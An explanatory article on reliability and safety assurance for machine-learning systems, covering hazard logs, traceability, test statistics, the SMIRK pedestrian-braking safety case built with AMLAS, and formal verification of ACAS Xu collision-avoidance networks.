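# Robustness and reliability requirements for AI systems: hazards, validation, version control and review

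## What a reliability programme for an AI system contains

A reliability programme is the set of records, tests, reviews and staff that an organisation uses to show that a system does its job safely, and to keep showing it as the system and its surroundings change. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, lists the steps that engineers already follow for safety-critical machines. They look for hazards, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, choose safeguards, write safety requirements, build to those requirements, test the result, watch it in service and document the whole process. An AI system needs all of these steps, but several depend on a person having written down what the software should do, which is not the case for a model that learned its behaviour from examples.

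### Reliability, robustness and safety

A lift in an office building is reliable if it comes when someone calls it, day after day, with a normal load. It is robust if it still comes when the power dips or a crowd gets in with luggage. Safety is a separate property. A lift can run on time for years with a door sensor that fails to detect a dog's lead, and a lift that stops at every odd sensor reading is safe but not much use.

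Reliability is how consistently a system meets its requirements under stated conditions and for a stated time. Robustness is how well it keeps its performance when inputs or conditions vary, by accident or by attack. A safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. These definitions stay close to the international standards quoted in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

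Calling an AI system robust means little without specifying the kind of variation it can handle. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners. They stress that evidence of robustness to one kind of change does not carry over to every other kind. For example, an image classifier that copes with random noise may still fail in fog.

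Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks that it does what people need in real use. Suppose a lift's specification says that the door must reopen when a block five centimetres wide is in the way. An engineer can verify that with a block in a minute. But the door could meet this specification and still close on a dog's lead, which is a validation problem because the specification itself is wrong. Usage of the two terms still varies. NIST is revising its framework, and its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments on how to define them.

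### Why older software-safety practice breaks down

The first difficulty in a reliability programme is specifying what the system should do. In the traditional method, as Kroll and Berzins (2022) describe it in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, people work out how the software should behave in each situation, and testers compare its actual behaviour with that description. For a learned model, developers instead choose a data set and a training objective, and the specification is whatever those two imply. Similarly, the National Academies report describes the specification of a learned component as its set of training examples. This is hard to avoid, because a team that could state the right behaviour for every possible input could probably program it without AI, according to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*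 (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard to the UK nuclear regulator.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the behaviour developers intend and the behaviour they specify. In one National Academies example of this gap, a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, a pattern in the pictures that nobody had asked it to use.

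An ordinary test may well have missed the snow. Teams usually measure a model's performance on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled cases kept out of training and tuning. They often make it by splitting one collection of data in two. Adelard warns that such a test cannot reveal a fault that both parts share, so if the bears stand in snow in both, the score still looks excellent. The score is also a poor guide to performance in a different setting. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was built on and those it now meets. The National Academies report gives the example of a medical imaging system that moves from a university hospital to one that treats mostly veterans or rural patients.

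An average score can hide a failure even when the setting stays the same. Kroll and Berzins imagine a system that identifies aircraft parts, most from aeroplanes and a few from helicopters. It could get every helicopter part wrong and still score well overall. Scoring each group separately would reveal the failure, but somebody has to know which groups to check, and Kroll and Berzins argue that no statistical procedure can determine that.

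Repairing a learned model also differs from repairing ordinary code. In ordinary code, a programmer finds the faulty line, changes it and retests the parts that depend on it. Because a learned model has no such line, the team changes the data or the training method and trains again, which can alter the model's behaviour on every input, including those it used to handle correctly. A behaviour that worked in one version and fails in a later one is a regression. Adelard notes that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the resulting model.

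Adelard concludes that testing alone is very unlikely to give the confidence that a safety system normally needs, so the wider system must tolerate the model's errors or catch them in time. This conclusion concerns nuclear plants, where safety requirements are extremely high. The National Academies report, which covers cars, robots and medicine as well, reaches much the same conclusion that machine perception will never be perfect and designers have to plan for its errors.

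### From a hazard to a test, and back

The records in a reliability programme form a chain that starts with a hazard, which is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. The team maintains a hazard log that lists each hazard with its causes, severity, controls, evidence and remaining risk.

The team derives a requirement from the hazard. Nobody can test "the system shall be robust", so Schnitzer and colleagues, who worked on a driverless regional train, break such concerns down until a yes-or-no check is possible. The requirement for a train on open track should cover fog and heavy rain, which matter little for a vehicle inside a factory. Some concerns, such as a poor choice of model design, have no natural numerical measure. The check can then be whether a fixed number of independent experts have reviewed and approved the reasons for the choice.

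The requirement determines which training and test data the team must collect. Each test case needs a reference label, the answer that counts as correct, which experts usually supply. Training then produces a model version, and the test compares that version's answers with the reference labels. If the result meets the requirement, the team releases the version and writes a release record, which identifies the exact weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model), data, code, settings and test results. After release, the team monitors the system for failures and unfamiliar inputs and adds what it finds to the hazard log.

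Traceability means recording the links from each hazard to a requirement, then to data, a model version and a test result. An investigator can then trace an accident to the test that should have caught the problem. The same records provide the evidence for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

In an invented example, a recycling plant uses a camera and a learned model to pick lithium batteries off a conveyor belt. The hazard is that the model misses a battery, which then reaches the shredder and starts a fire. The plant requires a miss rate below 1%, with dirty and crushed batteries included. Staff photograph the belt, experienced sorters mark the batteries in the photographs, and the team sets aside 300 marked batteries as test cases. Version 7 of the model finds all 300, so the plant releases it and files the release record. Each week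 a worker searches a sample of the sorted waste by hand. In the fourth month she finds disposable vapes, which have a battery inside a plastic tube and were rare when staff took the photographs. The team adds vapes to the hazard log as a new cause of missed batteries, the sorters label new pictures, and version 8 has to pass the old 300 cases as well as the new ones.

The plant's log would also list controls that don't involve the model, such as a heat sensor and sprinklers above the shredder. Published methods cover parts of the chain in more detail. AMLAS, for example, is a method for building a safety case for a learned component stage by stage. The EU AI Act legally requires some of this work for high-risk systems.

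### When to review, and who does it

Evidence about a model goes out of date. One requirement that Owotogbe and colleagues drew from the literature is that teams reassess robustness repeatedly, or whenever data, users, attacks, models or deployment conditions change. In practice, a programme needs reviews on scheduled dates, after changes and after incidents. Any of these can lead to revalidation (repeating validation).

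Scheduled reviews are meant to catch slow drift. For example, the mix of rubbish on a conveyor belt changes a little every month, but never enough in one day to prompt a review.

A reliability programme needs change control, which sets rules in advance for who may change a system, what they must test first and how they undo a change. Adelard says that any change to the data, the algorithm or the training process will probably require complete revalidation of the model, and that a change in the surroundings, such as a new camera above the belt, can make the old test data unsuitable. Adelard accepts that this may limit AI to systems whose owners expect very few updates. A company that retrains every week could not revalidate completely each time if people had to check each test result by hand. It might reasonably use a smaller test where failures do little harm, but it cannot safely test only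 the behaviour it meant to change, because it has no good way to predict which other behaviours changed.

When an outside supplier updates a model, data or a service, the update should trigger a review just as the organisation's own would. This is possible only if the supplier announces the update or monitoring detects it. Two practitioners surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues noticed that none of the 43 draft requirements dealt properly with models, data and services from outside suppliers. The researchers rechecked their 74 studies, found support for the point and added a 44th requirement.

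After an incident or near miss, the team should check the hazard log as well as fix the fault. If the log already listed the hazard, a control or test failed, and traceability shows which one. If not, the original search for hazards was incomplete and may have missed similar ones.

At least four roles go with this work:

- The owner answers for the system and has the authority to withdraw it.
- The safety lead keeps the hazard log and judges whether the evidence meets each requirement.
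- Domain experts label the test cases. At the recycling plant these are the sorters, who also know which kinds of battery people tend to overlook.
- The independent reviewer checks the evidence and has no stake in the release.

In a small organisation one person may fill two of these roles, but the reviewer should not be someone who built the system. The National Academies report goes further and recommends a separate verification and validation team that sets its own data requirements. A separate team costs more, but if it gathers its own pictures, it is less likely to repeat a flaw in the original data, such as every bear being photographed in snow. The report also suggests that several teams write the requirements independently and compare them, with close agreement taken as a sign that the requirements are sound.

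### How much a test result proves

Version 7 at the recycling plant missed none of its 300 test batteries. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding all $n$ batteries is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

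If 300 test cases produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, because a system with a higher true rate would pass all 300 less than one time in twenty. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the exact minimum for a 1% rate at 299 cases and credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons as a guard against calling a technique safe merely because nothing has gone wrong yet.

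A single miss among the 300 batteries would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the plant would need roughly 470 cases in total, with no other misses, to support "below 1%" again. The rule also applies to each subgroup separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If 30 of the 300 batteries were dirty, zero misses would support only "below 10%" for dirty ones.

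Most test scores include some failures, and for these the usual 95% margin of error on a score $s$ from $n$ cases is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

A score of 90% on 1,000 cases therefore has a margin of about 1.9 points, so the true figure plausibly lies between 88.1% and 91.9%. If the next version scores 91% on another 1,000 cases, that is no real evidence of improvement. Running both versions on the same cases and counting where their answers differ gives a more precise comparison. The formula is unreliable near 100%. For a perfect score it gives a margin of zero, so the rule of three is needed instead.

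| Independent test cases | Upper bound on failure rate if none fail | Margin on a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | ±5.9 points |
| 300 | 1% | ±3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | ±1.9 points |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | ±1.1 points |

Both calculations assume that the reference labels are correct and that the cases are independent. If 2% of the labels in a 1,000-case test are wrong, the score can be off by as much as 2 points, which is more than the margin of error, and the formula does not reflect this. Three hundred video frames of the same battery are much closer to one independent case than to 300.

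Finally, the test cases have to resemble those the system handles in use, in both kind and proportion. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. A second picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%, which is outside the margin of error of both results. Larger tests with the same proportions would have narrowed the margins of error without correcting the results.

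A test set that copies real proportions contains very few of the rare cases that cause the worst harm, so Adelard accepts test data that concentrates on particular concerns. A team can test enough of these cases and still get a realistic overall score if it records which group each case belongs to. It can then test enough dirty batteries to measure the system's performance on them, report that result separately, and weight the groups by their real frequency to get the overall score. Wiesbrock's two testers could have reached 90.7% this way with the pictures they already had.

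## A pedestrian braking system: from hazard to test result

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system for cars that runs only in a simulator. Its radar detects an object ahead, a learned model checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and the software brakes at full force if a collision with a pedestrian is less than four seconds away. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the complete safety case for the learned part, along with the code, 185 GB of images and the test records. They believed it was the first fully open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system, and it remains the fullest public example of the chain from a hazard to a measured result. They warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

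A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to handle. SMIRK's domain is very narrow. It covers a single-lane country road with clear markings, an overhead sun, a top speed of 70 km/h and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could finish a whole safety case, which still took a two-year project with six organisations.

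### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements on the roads we designed it for". Nobody can check that directly, so developers break it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test report or an inspection record. An assessor who disagrees can then point to a particular step.

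Engineers often draw this structure as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. A rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram holds the strategy for splitting it up, and a circle at the bottom of each branch holds the evidence. Boxes with rounded ends give the context, such as a description of the road, and ovals hold assumptions and justifications. A small diamond marks a claim that still needs support. Teams can save a lot of work by reusing a tree as a template with blanks to fill in. But Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that reuse can be dangerous if the template does not suit the new system.

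AMLAS, the method that SMIRK's developers followed, is a set of such templates and a process for filling them in. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the process into six stages, each ending with a completed argument for one main claim.

| Stage | Work | Main claim at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which system safety requirements fall to the learned component | The component satisfies them in its defined environment |
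| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements for a model | The model's development satisfies the system requirements |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Test the model independently on unseen data | The model satisfies each safety requirement |
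| 6. Deployment | Build the model into the system and test again | The requirements still hold in operation |

The stages use or produce 34 artefacts, lettered A to HH. Six are the blank templates, six are the completed arguments, and the others include descriptions, requirements, data sets, logs and test results. Teams are supposed to go back and forth between stages. For example, if a model does badly in bright sunlight, the team may return to stage 3 and collect more images of sunny scenes.

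AMLAS covers only the learned component and does not determine how much risk is acceptable. Its first argument includes an explicit assumption that the right safety requirements have already been derived from an analysis of the whole system. For SMIRK, that analysis followed ISO 21448, then a draft standard, which deals with hazards that arise when a road vehicle is working as designed. The older ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. A detector can miss a pedestrian even when every part is working, so ISO 26262 alone would not cover SMIRK's main hazard. Under ISO 21448, engineers test the hazardous situations they know about, search for unknown ones, and change the design if too much risk remains. Neither the standard nor SMIRK's safety case covers deliberate attacks.

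### Two opposite hazards

The project's hazard workshop identified two ways for the learned component to cause harm. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. A missed pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. (The usual worry is a collision from behind, although SMIRK's own domain has no car behind.)

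One system requirement covers both hazards: SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this into two requirements for the learned component. For missed pedestrians, the component must identify the pedestrian whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away. For ghost braking, it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The ghost-braking requirement is narrower than the hazard because it does not cover false detections that do resemble the training data, as a scarecrow might.

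The team then added numerical limits. The component may miss a pedestrian within 50 m in at most 7% of images. A single missed image matters little when the camera takes ten a second, so the team also limited repeated misses. In 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the component may miss the pedestrian at most once. To limit ghost braking, it may make at most one false detection within 80 m per 1,000 images. It must also find the pedestrian in 93% of cases within 80 m, place them within 50 cm of their true position and process ten images a second. The 80 m figure fits the four-second rule, since a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 m in that time.

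To meet four robustness requirements, the component must work throughout the domain, whatever the pedestrian's upright pose, size or appearance. The ones on size and appearance came from a formal inspection, in which reviewers read the requirements individually and then met to compare findings.

The origin of the numbers is a weak point. The 93% is an illustrative figure from the AMLAS guidance, which the team adopted after checking that it was feasible. The published case does not derive it from an acceptable collision rate. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a better way to set such a limit, for a stop-sign detector. The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They then work out how many signs a car meets in that distance, how many images the camera takes of each one and what distance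 the car needs to stop. The resulting requirement is to detect a sign in 95% of images within 80 m. However, Hawkins does not give the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, so a reader cannot repeat the calculation.

### From requirements to three sets of images

SMIRK's data requirements state that images must be relevant to the domain, complete, balanced and accurately labelled. A table links them to the safety requirements. For instance, the 7% limit on missed pedestrians leads to a requirement for images of every type of pedestrian in the domain, and the ghost-braking requirement leads to one about which other objects the images should show. The specification contains 20 data requirements, but the table has columns for only 19. The missing requirement is for both positive and negative examples, meaning images with and without pedestrians. The omission is unfortunate because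 negative examples turned out to be the weakest part of SMIRK's data.

Scripts generated the images. Eight human figures each walked or ran through 616 scenarios, and five plain shapes each crossed the road in 20. The simulator knows which pixels belong to the pedestrian, so it supplied the reference labels without any human labelling. AMLAS requires three separate data sets, and the team divided the figures among them:

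| Data set | Purpose | Figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Training and tuning | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Developers' own check of a candidate model | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Independent test before release | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

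This split is much stricter than a random one, which would put almost identical frames of the same walk into both training and test data. It also means that the model never saw a child or a construction worker during training, so the training data did not meet the requirement to include every type of pedestrian, although the data as a whole did. All three sets come from one simulator and one landscape, so they could share a flaw, as in the example of the bears in the snow.

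Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect verification data to look for realistic ways to break the model, and to keep the details of the data from its developers. SMIRK used separate teams, with Semcon and the research institute RISE building the model and engineers from the company Infotiv running the verification. The verification data were less adversarial than Hawkins and colleagues want, because they came from the same scripts as the training data, with new figures and shapes.

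### The model and the check for unfamiliar inputs

The team trained YOLOv5s as the detector, an existing design that draws a box around each suspected pedestrian and gives the box a confidence score. Lowering the confidence needed to report a pedestrian reduces misses but increases false detections. The team set this threshold at 0.448, which gave about one false detection per 1,000 images on part of the development data.

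With the new shapes in the internal test data, the threshold no longer kept false detections within the 0.1% limit. The detector made 444 false detections within 80 m, a rate of 0.42%. It mostly mistook cones for pedestrians, and less often spheres.

SMIRK therefore has a second learned model, an anomaly check, that checks for inputs unlike the training data. The software cuts out the part of the image around the detected pedestrian and stretches it to a standard shape. A network called an autoencoder compresses this picture to about 3% of its size and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learned from the development images, so it rebuilds similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture exceeds a set threshold, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the driver in control.

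The team needed several attempts to get this to work. When they gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, the background outweighed the difference between a pedestrian and a cone. The check was also unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 m away. If the check rejects an object even once beyond that distance, SMIRK ignores the object from then on, whatever later images contain.

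### Test results, and a construction worker

The verification set contained 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

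The largest position error was 12.8 cm, well within the limit of 50 cm. The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections by a factor of two. The anomaly check fixed this by rejecting every cube and pyramid, but it also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927.

In the last row of the table, the written requirement allows repeated misses in 1% of runs, but the test used a limit of 3%. The result of 2.3% is within the test's limit but does not meet the written requirement. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, and they do not explain why the limit changed.

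The subgroup results show a larger problem. The verification data contain one woman, one child and one man, a construction worker, so the score for men is his score alone. The anomaly check added 13 misses for the woman, 203 for the child and 2,546 for the worker. All these extra misses occurred within 50 m, where the worker appears in roughly 29,000 images. The complete component therefore missed him in about 9% of those images. The team applied the 7% limit to all pedestrians together, so this result does not formally break it, but it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the component work whatever the pedestrian looks like.

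The paper examines children closely, as the most troublesome group, and finds that the component missed the child in only 0.81% of images within 50 m, but it does not discuss the worker. Perhaps the check rejected him because it was trained on three figures in casual and office clothes. A limit for each figure would have exposed the problem, whatever the cause.

Pedestrians partly out of view at the edge of the image were harder still to detect, and the component found 78% of them. The team expected this difficulty and recorded it in a log of known errors, as AMLAS requires, so that designers of other parts of a car could allow for it. The team also logged the detector's difficulty with distant children, who fill very few pixels. Beyond 80 m, where the limits no longer apply, the component found the child only 76% of the time.

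### Why the whole system needs its own tests

A false detection by the model does not always mean ghost braking. The usual score for a box is the area where it overlaps the reference box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. SMIRK's team counted a detection as correct if this score was at least 0.5. A loose box around a real child 75 m away therefore counts as a false detection, even though braking would be right. Most of the false detections that remained after the anomaly check were of this kind.

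Image-by-image scores can also overstate the system's performance. If the check rejects a pedestrian in even one image, SMIRK ignores that pedestrian for the rest of the encounter, but the 3.2% miss rate counts this as one missed image.

The team therefore ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. There were 2,430 possible combinations of starting point, distance, speed and other settings for pedestrians alone, so the team chose a small set in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. They then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10%.

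SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. The car still hit the pedestrian twice. In one case, the pedestrian was in the car's path 15 m away, and the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before the collision. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car barely slowed from 16 m/s before hitting them. Both tests count as passes because the criterion is only that SMIRK starts to brake. Only a test of the whole system measures whether the car hits the pedestrian.

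These tests are too few to measure a failure rate. There were 26 runs with shapes, including repeats. By the rule of three, that many runs without ghost braking show only that its rate is below about 11%, even if every run counts as independent. The construction worker appeared in four scenarios and their four repeats. If SMIRK ignored him in 9% of encounters, all eight runs would still succeed nearly half the time. The image tests are numerous enough to reveal this problem, and the system tests could show whether it leads to collisions, but somebody would have to notice it in the image tests and then design more system tests.

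### What the developers learned

The developers' main regret about the simulator is that the model saw few negative examples, meaning objects other than pedestrians, because a script had to place every object on the simulated road. About 2% of the development images had no pedestrian, and only 0.23% showed a cylinder, yet the cylinders proved essential for teaching the model to tell people from shapes. A camera on a real road would have recorded dogs, bins and signposts without anyone planning it. Borg and colleagues consider how to specify negative examples for simulated data an open question.

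The developers also spent a lot of time agreeing on what the detection scores meant. Newcomers did not understand how a detected pedestrian could count as a false positive. There is also no false-positive rate in the ordinary sense, because an image contains no countable set of places where the detector correctly found nothing. The developers recommend training everyone on a project in these terms. They used a separate term, "ghost braking", for mistaken braking by the whole system.

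Their third lesson is about the formula that ranks candidate models after training. YOLOv5's default formula gives 90% of the weight to an average score over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, which favors tightly fitting boxes. An emergency brake doesn't need a tight box, so the team used only the score at 0.5. They considered adding terms for gender or size but decided that a simple formula was easier to explain to an assessor. This choice is reasonable, but the ranking therefore didn't take into account whether a model detected different pedestrians equally well. The formula also applied only to the detector, whereas the anomaly check caused most of the worker's misses.

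The safety case covered only one pedestrian on an empty road, but it needed a dozen requirements for the learned component, 20 for the data and a paper of around 70 pages. The project also had non-technical difficulties. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what. Nobody can recheck a safety case without its data, but no partner would promise to host the images in the long term until the national organisation AI Sweden agreed to.

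### What simulator evidence leaves unproved

AMLAS calls for the team to argue that the test platform is similar enough to the platform on which the system will run. SMIRK is tested and run in the same simulator, so this claim is true almost by definition, but for a real car it might be the hardest claim in the safety case to support. Hawkins and colleagues say that a team using simulated data must identify the gaps between simulation and reality and show that they do not matter for safety, and that the simulator may need separate approval.

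SMIRK has major limitations. The simulated scenes hardly vary, apart from moving clouds, and the car stood still while the camera recorded the training images. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all shapes have the same simple spherical one. The developers accept that more realistic signatures could have changed the system test results. In earlier work, some of the developers found that very similar tests gave considerably different results in two simulators, so SMIRK's results may not hold in another simulator, let alone on a road.

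Failures in a simulator are more informative than successes. A detector that mistakes a cone for a person in perfect light probably has a problem that would persist in rain, whereas passing the same test shows only that it can handle a very easy version of the task. Simulation is still valuable for scenes too dangerous to stage, such as a child running towards a moving car. SMIRK also shows that a team outside the University of York could carry out AMLAS from start to finish, which was the project's aim.

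### Standards, templates and tools since SMIRK

Researchers have since built safety cases for parts of other driving systems, including the software in Baidu's open-source Apollo that predicts how other road users will move. ISO/PAS 8800, a later specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, requires several practices that SMIRK's developers adopted by choice. As Hawkins explains, developers must trace each AI safety requirement either to a requirement on the AI system or to a possible cause of failure, and must link data requirements to safety requirements. Every test case needs a pass criterion, and developers must test both the components and the integrated system. They must also tell the makers of the surrounding system if the AI meets its requirements for only some inputs, which seems to apply to SMIRK's construction worker.

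Hawkins's stop-sign example includes conditions that SMIRK left out, such as rain, fog, glare and damaged signs. The images came from Germany and the car is for British roads, so the team removed signs that do not exist in Britain. They also had too few images of heavy rain, so they added artificial ones. The chosen model met its required score up to a haze setting of 0.5. A team using this result would still have to show how thick a real fog that setting represents.

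The required score in this example is mean average precision, a single number that combines missed signs, false detections and the fit of the boxes. Hawkins says that developers must justify why the chosen value satisfies all three safety requirements. Without that justification, a model could improve on one requirement and get worse on another with no change in its score. SMIRK's developers saw the same danger in the ranking formula.

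AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say that generative models are not their main concern. Some newer driving systems use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and plain-language instructions into driving actions. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers one argument template for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones. As with SMIRK's two hazards, either template is easy to satisfy alone, because a car could refuse every instruction or obey every one.

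Yu and colleagues applied the templates to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator, in nine situations such as overtaking and reversing. They note that an instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another, so a test case would need a label for the instruction and the scene together. Their work structures the argument but includes no test campaign like SMIRK's to supply the evidence. Such a campaign would be harder to design than SMIRK's, because people can phrase an instruction in endless ways, while SMIRK's simulator had eight figures.

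Another recent paper, *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026), presents VNVSPEC, a tool meant to keep the links in a safety case from breaking. It stores requirements as structured data next to the code, and programmers mark each test with the identifier of the requirement it checks. Each automatic test run records a pass, fail or inconclusive result, and a requirement that needs a test but has none counts as inconclusive. The tool also contains lists of clauses from ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and other standards, so it can report which clauses no requirement addresses. Its developers have tried it on its own 36 requirements and on artificial sets of up to 10,000, but not yet on a vehicle.

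A tool like this could probably have exposed the data requirement missing from SMIRK's table, if the team had entered it as a requirement that needs a test. It would not have caught the change from 1% to 3%, because its automatic rules check how a requirement is worded, not whether its test uses the same number. A reviewer still has to compare the numbers in each requirement with those in its test. The older tools Doorstop and OpenFastTrace detect outdated links, but VNVSPEC does not, and its test evidence never expires. By default, a failed requirement does not stop the test run.

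## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking a neural network on every input

SMIRK's developers could test only a sample of the images its camera might record. When a system has few enough possible inputs, a team can test all of them. The best-known candidate is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises a drone whether to turn away from a nearby aircraft. Its advice comes from a large table computed in advance. Engineers have trained small neural networks to replace the table, and they can check each network's answers against it.

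### A table of advice and its replacement

ACAS Xu uses seven numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. It then advises either "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

The designers divided each number into steps, such as 41 distances and 12 speeds, and calculated the expected cost of every option for every combination. This produced five tables of almost 90 million entries each, one for each possible previous piece of advice, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026). In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the option with the lowest cost.

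The tables take up several gigabytes, which is too much for typical aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies a prototype replacement made of 45 networks, which together fit in less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 internal nodes and handles one combination of the previous advice and the time to loss of vertical separation.

The networks only approximate the tables. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the table entries. The networks agreed with 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" entries, but with only 57% to 70% of the entries that call for a turn. Most entries require no turn, so an overall accuracy score would largely hide the most important failures.

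### Why testing a sample is not enough

Aviation requires extremely low failure rates. In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli wrote in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that life-critical systems are usually required to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one unit or 340 years for a thousand units running continuously.

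Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait on average to see a single failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the wait is 1.1 million years when testing one unit and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once.

They also considered three ways around the problem:

- Developers can fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Using data from six programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last bug that had to go would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.
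- Testers can run the software faster than real time. This helps only if the software receives inputs rarely, and a flight control system receives ten or more a second.
- Several teams can write separate versions of the program, which then vote. The calculation for this design assumes that the versions fail independently, and nobody can confirm that by experiment at such low failure rates.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is relatively modest.

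Earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, according to Katz and colleagues. Even with no failures, the rule of three would support only the claim that the failure rate is below two per million for encounters like the simulated ones. A team can avoid these limits of sampling by proving a property for a whole region of inputs, or by checking every input.

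### Proving that small changes do not matter

One property worth proving is local robustness, which means that the advice stays the same when the inputs change slightly. If $f(x)$ is the network's advice for input $x$, the network is $\delta$-locally robust at $x$ when

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \delta$$

So every input number may change by up to $\delta$, all at once, without changing the advice. (Using one $\delta$ for distances, angles and speeds makes sense only if they are first scaled to similar ranges.)

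A locally robust network can still give wrong advice. For example, a network that always advises a left turn is perfectly robust. A good network has to change its advice at some boundary, and it can't be robust close to that boundary. Katz and colleagues therefore expect engineers to set an acceptable $\delta$ separately for each point.

Testing cannot prove this property, because there are infinitely many values of $x'$. A solver instead searches for a counterexample, meaning an $x'$ within the limit that gets different advice. Each node in these networks computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. The network is therefore a set of linear equations plus a two-way choice at each node. With 300 nodes there are $2^{300}$ combinations of choices, far too many to try one by one. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids most of them:

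1. It writes down the network's equations, the limits on the inputs and the condition that the advice changes.
2. It calculates the range of values that each node can take. If a node's sum is always positive or always negative in this region, its choice is settled.
3. It looks for values that satisfy everything at once, repairing one violation at a time.
4. If the same node keeps causing violations, it splits the problem into a positive case and a negative case and continues with each.
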